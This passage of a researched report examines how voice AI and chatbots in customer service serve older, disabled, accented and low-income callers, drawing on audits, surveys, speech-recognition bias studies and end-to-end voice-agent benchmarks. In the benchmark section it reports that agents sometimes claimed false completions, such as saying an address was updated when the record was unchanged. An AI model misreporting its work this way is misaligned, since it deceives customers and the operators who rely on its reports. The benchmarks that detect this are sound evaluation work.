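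Older customers gained most, which goes against a common assumption but fits the account of menus above. People who struggled to keep nine options in mind have more to gain from saying what they want. But the comparison is between a speech system and a phone menu, with staff still available behind both, so it doesn't show what happens when the speech system replaces the staff.

The finding about demand for human agents is also less firm than the rest. *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service*, an earlier version from 2020 by Wang, Huang and colleagues, found no significant increase in that demand. Managers should still staff for an increase in the first months, because having too few agents then does more damage than having too many.

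Complaints are a crude measure of service. In *Does Customers' Emotion toward Voice-Based Service AI Cause Negative Reactions?*, Li, Liu and colleagues studied a Chinese telecommunications company that replaced its phone menu with a speech system in January 2019. They used software to classify the customer's emotion as positive, neutral or negative in 285,106 conversations from the following month. Only 0.58% of the conversations led to a complaint.

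Their figures also let us work out which conversations led to complaints. The software labelled 20,060 conversations as negative, and about 193 of these (roughly 1%) led to a complaint. About 1,466 of the 1,665 complaints (88%) came from conversations labelled neutral. Negative conversations were more likely to lead to a complaint, but a company that looked only at those would have missed most of the customers who complained.

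If so few dissatisfied customers complain, a fall in complaints could mean that more problems were solved or that more people gave up. The first explanation seems likelier in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, because complaints rose when speech recognition failed, as expected if complaints reflect real problems. Still, people who find it hardest to make themselves understood may also find it hardest to complain. Speech recognisers have improved a great deal since 2019, so the failures in these studies may be rarer now.

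### Social Security's phone line

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement and disability benefits, so many people who call its national number are old or disabled. Since August 2024 it has used a new phone platform that includes a bot for 74 common questions. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's Office of the Inspector General, covers the year to September 2025.

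The agency served 68 million callers that year, 65% more than the year before. Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000. Staff answered 9.3 million callers who stayed on the line and called back another 23.8 million, a total of about 33 million. Judging by the same audit's figures for total and automated calls, staff served about 38 million the year before. So automation accounted for the whole increase, and staff served fewer people. These figures are approximate because the auditors didn't check the earlier year's data, and because until April 2025 the agency counted automated responses instead of calls, so one caller could count several times.

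"Served" here is close to containment. A caller who heard an answer about replacement Medicare cards and hung up satisfied counts as served, whether or not the answer was right or the one she needed. The agency surveyed callers who had spoken to an employee, and 87% of those who replied said their problem was solved on the first contact. Callers who got only the bot weren't offered the survey. They could leave feedback on a website, but people who prefer the phone because they can't use the internet are unlikely to do that. The 87% therefore doesn't cover the channel that was growing fastest.

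The Social Security Administration's main measure of waiting time, the average speed of answer, counts a caller who accepts an immediate offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. In June 2025 the average was 13.3 minutes, but people who stayed on hold waited an average of 64.5 minutes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). If four in five callers count as zero, a wait of 64.5 minutes for the fifth brings the average to about 13 minutes. People who accepted a callback in September 2025 waited just over an hour for it. Some might prefer that to staying on hold, but it is hard on a caller who has borrowed a phone or needs a relative beside her to interpret. About 25 million calls in the year also ended without any service, and the averages leave out the time those callers spent waiting. Some of them gave up, some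 missed the callback, and others reached a line that was full. The agency also cancelled callbacks it hadn't made by the end of the day.

The auditors nevertheless concluded, with good reason, that the published figures were accurate by their own definitions and that the service had improved. By September 2025 callers who held waited 19 minutes, compared with 51 minutes the previous October. The number of employees available for the line fell from about 4,700 to just over 4,000, but in July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 people a day from local offices to answer calls. The average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. The reassigned staff seem to account for much of that drop, and the auditors didn't examine how their absence affected the local offices.

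Automation has since taken on more. According to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), the agency reported that call routing and its automated voice system handled 40% of calls in the year to September 2026, and that the average speed of answer was 5.6 minutes. The National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare, an advocacy group, doubts the agency's speed figures, citing reports of calls marked as completed whether or not the caller reached a person. The audit gives some reason to trust the agency's calculations. But none of these measures separates callers by age, language or disability, which is a harder problem. If an 85-year-old woman hung up because the bot couldn't understand her, the agency's service scores would not fall.

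### Chatbots and other digital tools in banking

The CFPB's 2023 review of bank chatbots drew on customers' complaints, at a time when many chatbots recognised only particular phrases. Complaints show how a chatbot can fail but not how often, because customers who got what they wanted have no reason to complain.

The Payments Association's *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers* (2026) reports an online survey of 2,000 UK adults that the polling company Opinium carried out in April 2026. The survey found that 17% of vulnerable adults had left a banking or payment task incomplete because a digital or AI-powered tool didn't work for them, compared with 5% of other adults. The Payments Association is a trade body for payments companies, so it had little reason to exaggerate its members' failures.

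"Vulnerable" here follows the broad definition used by the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. It covers people with health conditions, little money to fall back on, a recent upheaval such as a bereavement, or weak financial or digital skills. In this sample, 59% of adults had at least one of the four. The failure rate rose with the number of these characteristics, from 10% for people with one to 18% with two, 37% with three and 42% with all four. Only about 60 people, 3% of the sample, had weak skills, so at most 60 had all four characteristics, and the 42% figure could easily be off by ten or more percentage points in either direction. The rise from 10% to 18% is better supported.

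"Digital or AI-powered tool" is also a broad term. The survey asked about fingerprint and face login, spending categories and automated phone systems as well as chatbots, so the 17% could include failed fingerprint logins and is not a failure rate for AI agents. Half of vulnerable adults under 35 also said they used a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud and is mainly for blind people. That is implausible unless many respondents took the term to mean something else.

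The survey has separate figures for chatbots, but only for opinions. Among vulnerable users, 34% said automated phone systems made banking harder, and 28% said so of chatbots. Among other users, the figures were 31% and 19%. Both groups seem to find chatbots easier than phone systems, but the difference is only 6 points for vulnerable users, compared with 12 for others. The users of the two tools weren't all the same people, so this comparison is rough. If it holds, moving customers from phone menus to chatbots would help both groups but widen the gap between them.

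The difference by disability is small. Disabled adults had a task failure rate of 14.6%, compared with 11.4% for non-disabled adults. If about a fifth to a quarter of the sample was disabled, which would fit the survey's other figures, the margin of error on that 3.2-point difference is between three and four points. Disabled people may well fail more often, but this survey can't establish it. It also groups together blind, deaf and autistic customers and people with chronic pain, who have very different difficulties with chatbots.

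### Why older people reported fewer failures

Younger adults were more likely to report a failure, with 18% of those aged 18 to 34 doing so, compared with 13% of those aged 35 to 54, 10% of those aged 55 to 64, and 6% of those 65 or older. This is the result most likely to be misused, because a bank could take it as proof that older customers cope well with its digital service when there are at least three other explanations.

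The first explanation, which the Payments Association itself gives, is that people who use a tool more often have more chances to experience a failure. The survey counted the share of people who had one, and use falls steeply with age. Among vulnerable adults, 65% of under-35s used a budgeting app, compared with 10% of those 65 and over.

The number of tasks people attempt could reverse this comparison. In an invented example, 1,000 younger customers each attempt 100 tasks a year with digital tools, and 1,000 older customers each attempt 20. If 180 of the younger customers and 60 of the older ones have one failure each, the rates per person match the survey, at 18% and 6%. But the older customers fail more often per attempt, 3 times in 1,000 compared with 1.8 for the younger ones.

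The second explanation is that people who avoid a tool can't report that it failed. Suppose half of the 1,000 older customers don't use the digital service, because they tried it once years ago or don't expect to manage it. The 60 failures then come from 500 people and 10,000 attempts, which is 6 in 1,000. An online survey makes this worse, because it leaves out people who aren't online, and the older people who answer are probably among the more confident with computers. Researchers call this selection bias, meaning that the way people enter the sample is related to what the researcher wants to measure. Here the sample is most likely to miss the customers whom a digital-only service would hurt most.

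The third is that failures can go unnoticed. A customer who believed a false message that her payment had gone through would answer that she had completed the task. Younger people who check their balance on a phone several times a week may catch this sooner than someone who waits for a paper statement. Some people may also blame themselves for a failure instead of the tool. It is hard to say how much either of these matters, and the survey has no account records to check the answers against.

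None of this proves that older people fail more often. They may do simpler things online, or have learned to go straight to a branch for anything complicated. The field experiment by Wang and colleagues also suggests that older customers can gain from better automation. The survey does show that younger adults report many failures, so a bank that reserved its human agents for pensioners would miss many of the people who need them. But it provides little evidence of what would happen to older customers if the bank closed the branch or phone line they use now, because the closure would push people who have so far avoided the digital channel into using it.

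Among vulnerable people who had a failure, 27% gave up on the task, 14% suffered a financial loss such as a missed payment, and 14% had someone else finish it for them. These percentages describe about 200 people, so the last two represent fewer than 30 each. A careful count of costs should treat the customer, the helper and the bank separately, because when a daughter finishes a task for her father, she does the work while he loses little and the bank loses nothing.

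### Customers on low incomes

Commonwealth, a US non-profit unrelated to the Australian bank, studied customers with low and moderate incomes. It worked with Michigan State University Federal Credit Union and boost.ai, which supplied the credit union's chatbot, Fran. Commonwealth surveyed 273 people who had used Fran during a two-month period, and also held interviews and focus groups.

For finding information on the website, 72% of customers preferred the chatbot to a person, and 55% did for paying bills or moving money between accounts. For financial advice or education, 80% wanted a person and 15% the chatbot. Customers mostly preferred the chatbot for tasks where a mistake would be obvious and do little harm, and staff for tasks with more at stake.

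These people had all chosen to use Fran, so the survey has the same selection problem as the British one. Commonwealth's national survey found that poorer households use such technology less, which suggests the problem is real for this group. The field test also didn't compare these customers with richer ones or report how often Fran failed. It can't show whether customers on low incomes fare worse with chatbots than others do.

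In the national survey, 61% of people said they had used a chatbot, but only 29% said they had used AI. Many people evidently don't think of chatbots as AI, so a question about "AI-powered" tools, such as the British one, may lead some respondents to leave out chatbot failures. Commonwealth advised companies to play down the AI in their chatbots to win trust. This advice is bad for customers, who need to know what they are dealing with to decide which tasks to trust it with.

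About a quarter of conversations with Fran went to a human agent. Commonwealth suggests that easy access to staff may be part of why people who were nervous about AI were comfortable with the chatbot. If so, a credit union that removed the staff because its members liked the chatbot could make them like it less.

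## Testing speech recognition on different speakers

In the field experiment by Wang and colleagues, customers complained more when the phone company's new speech system failed to recognise what they said. The experiment doesn't show who those customers were. Other researchers have tested which speakers are misrecognised by running recordings of different people through speech recognisers and counting the mistakes.

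### From sound to text

When a customer talks to a voice agent, the phone network compresses her voice, and the company's software often filters out noise and silence. A speech recogniser then turns the audio into text, which a language model uses to work out what she wants. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes the parts of a typical recogniser. One part matches the audio to the basic sounds of the language, and another estimates which sequences of words are likely. A decoder combines their results to pick the most probable transcript. An endpointer judges from the silence and the words so far whether the speaker has finished.

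A speech recogniser can use the surrounding words to work out an unclear one. If a caller mumbles the end of "I'd like to cancel my subscription", few other words would fit. But in an account number any digit can follow any other, so the recogniser has to rely almost entirely on the sound. Callers who pronounce words differently from the people in its training recordings are therefore likely to have the most trouble with numbers and names, which companies usually ask for first. Some newer voice agents pass the audio straight to a language model without a separate transcript, but they can't predict digits any better.

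### Word error rate and the account number

Researchers usually report the word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If a customer says "please refund the late fee" and the transcript reads "please we fund the fee", one word is wrong, one is extra and one is missing, which is three errors in five words, or 60%. The rate can go above 100% because extra words count as errors.

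The error rate depends partly on what the tester counts as an error. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 12% for one recogniser when differences in punctuation, capital letters and fillers such as "uh" were counted, and 6% on the same recordings when they were not.

Word error rate also treats every word alike, so it can make a service look worse or better than it is. Lea and colleagues at Apple tested the company's recogniser on people with a severe stutter and found a word error rate of 49%, but the voice assistant would have chosen the wrong action for only 18% of their commands. Software can often identify a simple request even when the transcript contains errors.

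Small differences in accuracy matter more when a caller has to give an account number, because every character must be right. Suppose a recogniser gets each character right 98% of the time. If errors are independent, it will get a ten-character number right 82% of the time (0.98 multiplied by itself ten times). At 90% accuracy per character, that falls to 35%. A gap of 8 points in accuracy per character therefore becomes a gap of 47 points in the share of callers who get past the account-number question.

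Real errors aren't independent. If a recogniser confuses one man's "five" with "nine", it will probably do so every time he says it. For a given average accuracy, this clustering means the system gets more numbers entirely right, but callers whose numbers it gets wrong will keep failing when asked to repeat them.

Tests of speech recognisers can easily miss this problem. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of older people reading 30 commands to Amazon's Alexa. They left out the only command with a phone number because it produced many errors for all speakers. Some of those errors may reflect how the software writes digits, but that command was also the most like the start of a service call.

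### Dialect

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognisers from five companies. The average word error rate was 35% for African American speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, which suggests pronunciation mattered more than vocabulary or grammar.

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, compared four ethnic groups from one region, the Pacific Northwest of the United States. The groups included ChicanX speakers (Americans of Mexican descent) and members of the Yakama, a Native American people. All the speakers were native English speakers. They read words aloud in the sentence "write ___ today", and the researchers ran the recordings through four commercial recognisers in 2022.

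| Recogniser | African American | Caucasian American | ChicanX | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Average | 20% | 15% | 23% | 21% |

Scott and colleagues describe the gaps as consistent across the four products, but the gaps in the table vary. IBM's recogniser had the same error rate for African American and Caucasian American speakers. Amazon's made fewer errors with every minority group than any of the other three made with Caucasian Americans. A company's choice of recogniser could therefore matter more to an African American caller than dialect does.

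The differences between groups are less reliable than the differences between products because each group had only four speakers, so one person whose speech was unusually hard to recognise would account for a quarter of a group's average. The products have also changed since 2022. Reading single words in a fixed sentence shows a person's pronunciation but almost nothing of their grammar.

In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) separated the effects of pronunciation and grammar on speech recognition bias. They used 10,036 stretches of speech from interviews with 223 African Americans and looked at one feature of each. The pronunciation feature is dropping the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" becomes "tes'". The grammar feature is leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". Both follow regular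 rules in African American English.

Leaving out "is" or "are" was associated with a word error rate 10 to 14 points higher in all five recognisers tested. Dropped consonants raised the rate by about 3 points at most, but all five recognisers were less likely to get the affected word right. When both features occurred together, their effects added up and didn't seem to amplify each other.

The smaller effect, from dropped consonants, may matter more in a service call. If a recogniser turns "she happy" into "she is happy", it makes one error in two words but keeps the meaning. But "refund", "payment" and "account" all end in consonant clusters, so dropped consonants can affect the words a billing call depends on. Mojarad and Tang didn't test which errors changed the meaning. They also relied on software to mark the dropped consonants, and it agreed with one human annotator 64% of the time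 and with another only 41%. Such mislabelling would probably make the effect look smaller than it is.

The five recognisers were all older or small models, with word error rates between 29% and 56%, so these figures don't indicate the error rates of a current commercial voice agent. The useful finding is that dialect affects different words in different ways, which an average over all words hides.

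### Age and cognition

Conditions that become more common in old age may cause more speech recognition errors than age itself. Cohn and colleagues found average word error rates of about 12% for 30 older adults with normal cognition, 14% for 28 with mild cognitive impairment and 32% for 25 with dementia. The difference between the first two groups wasn't statistically significant, and age had no significant effect after the researchers accounted for cognitive status and other characteristics. People with dementia spoke more slowly and quietly, and quieter speech was associated with more errors.

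The figure for dementia is probably too low for real calls. Cohn and colleagues excluded four people with severe impairment and left two others out of the analysis because they had trouble saying "Alexa" to start a command. The rest read from a script, which is easier than explaining a wrong charge from memory. Scripts may also hide a gap for people with mild impairment, who might hesitate or struggle to find a word in ordinary conversation. On the other hand, both recognisers were versions of OpenAI's Whisper small enough to run on a laptop. The larger one made fewer errors for everybody, and the improvement was greatest for people with dementia.

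Van Dijk and colleagues studied ten Dutch people aged 65 or over who spoke with a health chatbot while role-playing a peer, to avoid revealing their own medical details. The best recogniser, a large version of Whisper, had a word error rate of 6% by the more lenient count. Its accuracy for older people reading aloud was about the same as its published accuracy for Dutch speakers in general. A version that other researchers had trained further on older Dutch speakers did worse, at 14%, so a supplier's claim to have tuned a product for older customers isn't enough evidence that it serves them better.

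This is encouraging, but the recordings last only 11 minutes and the conversations had no younger speakers for comparison. Van Dijk and colleagues also prepared the correct transcripts by editing the output of the recogniser that ranked first, which may have favoured it. When one speaker answered "gaat wel", Dutch for "it's okay", an older version of Whisper transcribed it as a sentence thanking the audience for watching. Such invented sentences probably come from the online videos in Whisper's training data. The worst errors often involved very short replies, and callers to a company give many of these when they confirm a name or agree to a charge.

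*How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (Patel, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025) includes 68 older Dutch speakers in a larger collection of recordings of people talking to a machine. The small version of Whisper had a word error rate of 51% with them, compared with 17% with van Dijk's ten speakers. Differences in the recordings, the speakers and the counting rules must explain this, so a company can't assume that a published error rate will hold for its own callers. The best model in Patel and colleagues' paper had an error rate of 26% for native teenagers, 37% for older adults and 54% for non-native adults, so in that comparison speaking Dutch as a second language was a bigger disadvantage than being old.

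### Stuttering and slurred speech

People who stutter may repeat a word or part of one, stretch a sound, or have a block, in which they know what they want to say but no sound comes out. An endpointer, the software that detects when a speaker has finished, can treat a block as the end of a sentence. Lea and colleagues surveyed 61 people who stutter, and 41% said voice assistants often or always cut them off.

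An endpointer that waits longer interrupts fewer people but makes everyone wait longer for a reply. Apple had set its endpointer to cut off 3% of commands from the general population. When Lea and colleagues tested it on 41 people with a moderate or severe stutter, it cut off 23.8% of their commands, and more than half for seven of them. The researchers then raised the level of certainty the endpointer needed before it stopped listening, choosing the new settings from recordings of 50 other people with mild, moderate or severe stutters.

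| Endpointer setting | Commands cut off early | Typical delay after the speaker finishes |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds |

The study's main result, a 79.1% fall in premature endings, came from the mild setting, which added about 1.2 seconds to the typical delay. Two changes unrelated to endpointing lowered the word error rate from 25.4% to 9.9%. Adjusting the decoder to rely more on likely phrases and add fewer extra words brought the rate to 12.4%, and software that deleted repeated words brought it to 9.9%. The share of commands that would have led to the wrong action fell from 10.4% to 5.4%.

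A company that chooses a speech recogniser by its word error rate could miss that it cuts speakers off, because testers often calculate the rate from complete recordings. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, points out that such errors determine who is heard at all, even if the recogniser would have understood every word.

The two improvements in word error rate are unlikely to help much with account numbers. Favoring likely phrases is little use when every digit is equally likely, and software that deletes repeats could turn 4417 into 417. Lea and colleagues anticipated a similar problem with "oh", which their software deleted as a filler unless it meant zero. A voice agent should turn off such corrections while a customer reads out a number.

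Phone calls may also be harder than these tests. The participants recorded short commands alone in a quiet place, and some said they stuttered less when nobody was listening. Calls also pass through software that can remove the evidence of a block. *Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection* (Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues, 2026) simulated noise removal, compression and silence removal on podcast recordings. Stuttering detection software became much worse at finding blocks, but most of the loss disappeared when the researchers reset its threshold using the processed audio. They didn't test endpointers, but a company that adjusts one on clean recordings could easily choose the wrong setting for phone calls.

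Someone who stutters usually pronounces the words between interruptions clearly, so waiting and removing repeats can recover most of the sentence. Dysarthria, slurred speech caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles, blurs the sounds themselves. A longer pause lets a slow speaker finish, but it doesn't help the recogniser tell "fifteen" from "fifty". Cohn and colleagues cite research in which adapting a recogniser to one person reduced errors for people with atypical speech. That works for a device someone uses every day, but a bank that hears from a customer twice a year has few recordings to learn from and would need the customer's consent to keep them.

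### Which gaps are closing

Speech recognisers have improved for people who stutter, even without being adapted to them. Lea and colleagues ran their recordings through Apple's past models and found that the word error rate fell from 29.5% in 2017 to 19.9% in 2022. People with a mild stutter had a rate of 4.8%, about the same as people who don't stutter, so general progress seems to have closed the gap for them. For people with more severe stutters, adjusting the decoder and removing repeats reduced errors more than general progress had in five years.

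The results for accents are less hopeful. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. In each set, they compared standard American or southern British English with the accent that had the highest average word error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English. It narrowed reliably over time in only two sets, and in one of those, the recordings from the British Isles, it widened again with each of the latest releases.

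The other six gaps may still be shrinking. With only 16 recognisers, a modest improvement could easily fail to reach statistical significance, and picking the worst accent in each set makes the gap as large as possible. But a newer recogniser is not always better for every speaker. On one set of short sentences, the word error rate for speakers of English with a Nkore accent, from Uganda, was 65 points higher with a Meta recogniser designed to cover more than 1,000 languages than with the OpenAI recogniser released before it. That was a change of supplier rather than an update, but companies also change suppliers. A recogniser from Nvidia that ranked first on a public leaderboard was also worse with Nkore and Cantonese accents than versions of Whisper that were years older.

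Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers use. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations that the developers published for these recognisers took accents into account. A developer who tests only on standard American English may not notice when a new version gets worse for a Vietnamese speaker.

### Cheap fixes

A voice agent can wait longer after some questions than others. After a question with a yes or no answer, half a second is probably enough for most people. After "What is your account number?", waiting three seconds would also help callers who don't stutter, since many people pause between groups of digits or look for the next one on a card. Customers who have trouble could ask for longer waits throughout the call. Better software can also reduce early cut-offs without adding delay. Raju, Khare and colleagues did this in *Two-pass endpoint detection for speech recognition* by adding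 a second model that checks the endpointer's decision before the system acts on it.

Customers can also signal that they have finished. Some smartphones let a user hold down a button while speaking, and all 27 people in Lea and colleagues' survey who used this feature found it helpful, partly because they no longer felt rushed. On an ordinary call, the voice agent could invite callers to press the hash key when they are done.

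Reading an account number back to the caller works better than asking the caller to repeat it. At 90% accuracy per character, a caller who says a ten-character number twice has a 58% chance of getting it through intact at least once. If the voice agent instead reads the number back and the caller corrects only the wrong characters, accuracy per character rises to 99%, and the chance of getting the whole number right is 90%. This assumes that the caller notices every mistake and that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. Reading back three or four characters at a time makes mistakes easier to notice, especially for callers with poor hearing or memory.

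If the recogniser keeps confusing the same two digits, the remedy is to stop using speech. Keypad entry avoids the recogniser, but it has the same drawbacks as a phone menu for people with poor sight or arthritis, and the weakness that slurs a person's speech may also affect their hands. A voice agent should therefore offer both speech and the keypad from the start, and offer to transfer the caller to a person after two failures.

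### Choosing speakers, recordings and measures

A fair test needs more speakers than most of these studies had. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give a formula for the number of speakers needed in each group:

**speakers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread between speakers)² ÷ (gap to detect)²**

The two constants limit the risk of a false alarm to 5% and the risk of missing a real gap to 20%. If word error rates typically vary by 15 points from one speaker to another, which Herron and colleagues consider reasonable, a tester needs about 35 speakers per group to detect a gap of 10 points and about 140 to detect a gap of 5 points. With four speakers per group, as in the Pacific Northwest study, a tester could reliably detect only gaps of about 30 points or more. Recording each person for longer helps only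 a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between speakers.

The groups also have to be comparable. Herron and colleagues reanalysed a public collection of recordings from 593 people in which recognisers appeared to make about twice as many errors with men as with women. The men in it were much more likely to be African American. When the researchers compared men and women of the same ethnicity, age, first language and social background, the overall difference between the sexes disappeared, but the higher error rate for Black speakers remained. A tester should therefore record these details for every speaker. The tester should also average each person's results before averaging the group, so that one talkative participant doesn't skew the group's average.

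Herron and colleagues also suggest leaving out speakers with extreme error rates, since their results may reflect something peculiar to one person. That makes sense for a researcher studying the effect of a dialect, but it would be a mistake for a company deciding whether to replace its call centre, because customers with extreme error rates are the ones who won't be able to use the service. Patel and colleagues recommend reporting the median and the spread as well as the average, which keeps these customers' errors visible in the results.

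The test recordings should resemble the company's calls, with ordinary phone lines, background noise, and people explaining a problem in their own words as well as reading out numbers. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that phone compression degrades women's voices more than men's, which a test with studio recordings wouldn't reveal. The tester also has to decide what counts as a correct transcript for someone who stutters. *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a transcript of every sound from a transcript of what the speaker meant. Speech therapists need the first, but a company testing whether customers can use its service should use the second.

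Word error rate is worth reporting because it allows comparison with other studies, but three other measures better reflect how a service call goes: the share of callers in each group whose account number is recognised correctly, the share whom the endpointer cuts off, and the number of attempts each caller needs. Testing these can take fewer speakers when the gap between groups is large. If 82% of one group and 35% of another get their number through on the first try, about 15 people per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the figures are 82% and 72%, it takes about 270 per group. The company should repeat the test with the same recordings whenever its supplier changes the recogniser. Otherwise it won't know whether an update that improved the average made the service worse for one group.

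## Testing whole voice agents on complete tasks

Researchers have begun to test whole voice agents on customer service tasks from start to finish, with software playing the customer. They do this because testing the speech recogniser alone doesn't show whether the agent completes the task. An agent can transcribe every digit of an account number correctly and still credit the wrong order, or it can mishear a digit, read the number back and correct it.

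### How a simulated customer works

In 2024 Sierra, a company that sells AI customer service agents, released τ-bench, a widely used test of how agents handle complete tasks in written chat. A language model plays the customer, following private instructions about who she is and what she wants. The AI agent has a written company policy and tools for looking up and changing records in a database. In one retail task, a customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct her address. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. If the agent exchanged the puzzle but didn't correct the address, it fails the whole task. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer particular facts.

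The program ignores the agent's own account of what it did, so a task the agent falsely reports as complete counts as a failure even if the customer is satisfied.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 of these tasks into simulated phone calls to shops, airlines and phone companies. Most of the team work at Sierra, and one is at Princeton University. A language model writes the caller's words, including "um" and "at" for the @ sign, and a speech synthesiser speaks them in one of seven voices. The software then adds background noise and compresses the sound as a phone line would. While the agent is talking, the language model decides every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt. The researchers can replay a call with the same noise at the same moments, so they can change one condition and keep the others fixed.

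### The gap between voice and text

Ray and colleagues compared voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI with a text agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, which passed 85% of the tasks. They tested the voice agents on "clean" calls, with American voices and no background noise, and on "realistic" calls, with varied accents, noise, gaps in the sound, coughs and interruptions.

| Voice agent | All tasks, clean | All tasks, realistic | Retail tasks, clean | Retail tasks, varied accents only |
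|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 31% | 26% | 45% | 44% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% | 71% | 60% |
| xAI | 51% | 38% | 48% | 30% |

Most of the gap between text and voice agents appeared before the researchers added any noise or accents. Part of the reason is probably that a text agent can work through a problem silently before it replies, while a voice agent that says nothing for ten seconds sounds like a dropped call. GPT-4.1, an older text model that doesn't reason in this way, passed 54% of the tasks, only 3 points more than the best voice agent on clean calls.

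In the retail tasks, changing only the callers' voices lowered the pass rate of Google's agent by 1 percentage point, OpenAI's by 11 and xAI's by 18. That is about 1, 12 and 20 more failures out of 114 tasks. Chance probably explains part of xAI's drop, because its agent passed 39% of the tasks when callers had accents, noise and interruptions together, and noise is unlikely to have helped it.

The voices differ in more than accent. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs the same test with voices adapted from Sierra's. Its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes a woman in her early eighties, a Bengali man who sounds far from the phone, and a hurried Senegalese man with a strong French accent. The drop therefore combines the effects of accent, age, pace and sound quality. Still, a company that chose between OpenAI's and xAI's agents by their nearly equal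 overall scores on clean calls would have missed a large difference for some of its customers. Tests of speech recognisers on different accents also show that overall scores can hide such differences.

### Why the calls failed

Two annotators examined 91 failed calls on tasks that text agents, or voice agents in easier conditions, could complete. The agent made the first serious mistake in 77 of them, and the simulated caller made it in the other 14.

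Authentication, the step in which callers prove who they are, was the main bottleneck. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out letter by letter, and they could do nothing else without the right record. Every agent already had instructions to ask for spelling and to ask again if the lookup failed, so a buyer can't assume that adding these instructions will solve the problem.

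Mishearing caused 26 of the agents' 77 errors, and faulty reasoning caused 29. In another 12, the agent made something up. One told a caller "I've updated your shipping address" without having changed the record. Others completed one part of a request and left the rest undone.

The agents also had trouble taking turns. The xAI agent, which completed the most tasks, interrupted callers 84 times for every 100 of their turns. Google's failed to answer nearly a third of the time, and OpenAI's treated almost every cough or "mm-hmm" as a request. Interruptions don't fluster simulated callers, but a real caller who stutters or needs time to find a word might lose her place or give up. The agent that completed the most tasks could therefore be the worst choice for her.

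### Calling in another language

The accent test covers people who call in English. A customer with limited English proficiency may be better off with an agent that speaks her own language. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi, Korean and Mandarin. Native speakers reviewed the callers' language and voices. The researchers gave the callers local names and phone numbers but kept the underlying tasks the same.

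For the agents from OpenAI and Google, task completion in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi didn't differ significantly from English, but it was 18.8 percentage points lower in Korean and 9.5 points lower in Mandarin. Including xAI's agent reduced these gaps to 14.7 and 8.4 points. Voice agents completed fewer tasks than text agents in every language. The gap was 16.8 points in Spanish and 41.1 in Korean, where text agents completed 82% of tasks and voice agents 41%.

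Much of the loss in Korean and Mandarin came from the order of names. Callers correctly gave their family names first, as Korean and Chinese speakers do, but the agents often searched the database as if the given name came first. The OpenAI and Google agents found the right record by exact lookup in 81–85% of English calls, 60–74% of Mandarin calls and 26–56% of Korean calls. A company could fix part of this cheaply by having its software search both orders.

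The effect of other fixes depends on the product. Storing names in Chinese characters instead of the Roman alphabet helped OpenAI's agent complete 5 more of 30 Mandarin tasks but didn't change the result for Google's. With Hindi script, OpenAI's agent completed 8 fewer of 30 tasks. These tests are too small to show which script to use, but they are a reason to test each language separately.

The findings are good news for Spanish speakers in the US. A voice agent that answers at once and works equally well in English and Spanish could remove most of the gap in waiting times on phone lines like Florida Medicaid's. But the service could still be poor in both languages, since the Korean results imply that the voice agents completed only about 56% of tasks in English.

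The agents also differed in how long their calls took. xAI's agent completed 75% of tasks on average across the six languages, and its calls averaged 24.7 minutes. The best OpenAI version completed 56%, and calls with the OpenAI and Google agents averaged 12 to 14 minutes. In the earlier worked example, a failure costs the customer $15 and an hour of her time is worth $15. If her time on failed calls also counts, the xAI and OpenAI agents each cost her about $10 per call on average, because xAI's longer calls offset the benefit of its fewer failures. If a failure costs her $40, xAI's agent is clearly better. Comparing completion rates alone leaves out the value of the customer's time.

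### A television in the background

In September 2026, *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues) tested 14 voice systems on calls to an electricity company about bills and payments. Each caller made two to four requests. The researchers repeated the same tasks, rotating among four kinds of background.

| Background | Calls completed |
|---|---|
| None | 38.7% |
| Street noise | 41.4% |
| Café chatter | 27.4% |
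| Television | 8.6% |

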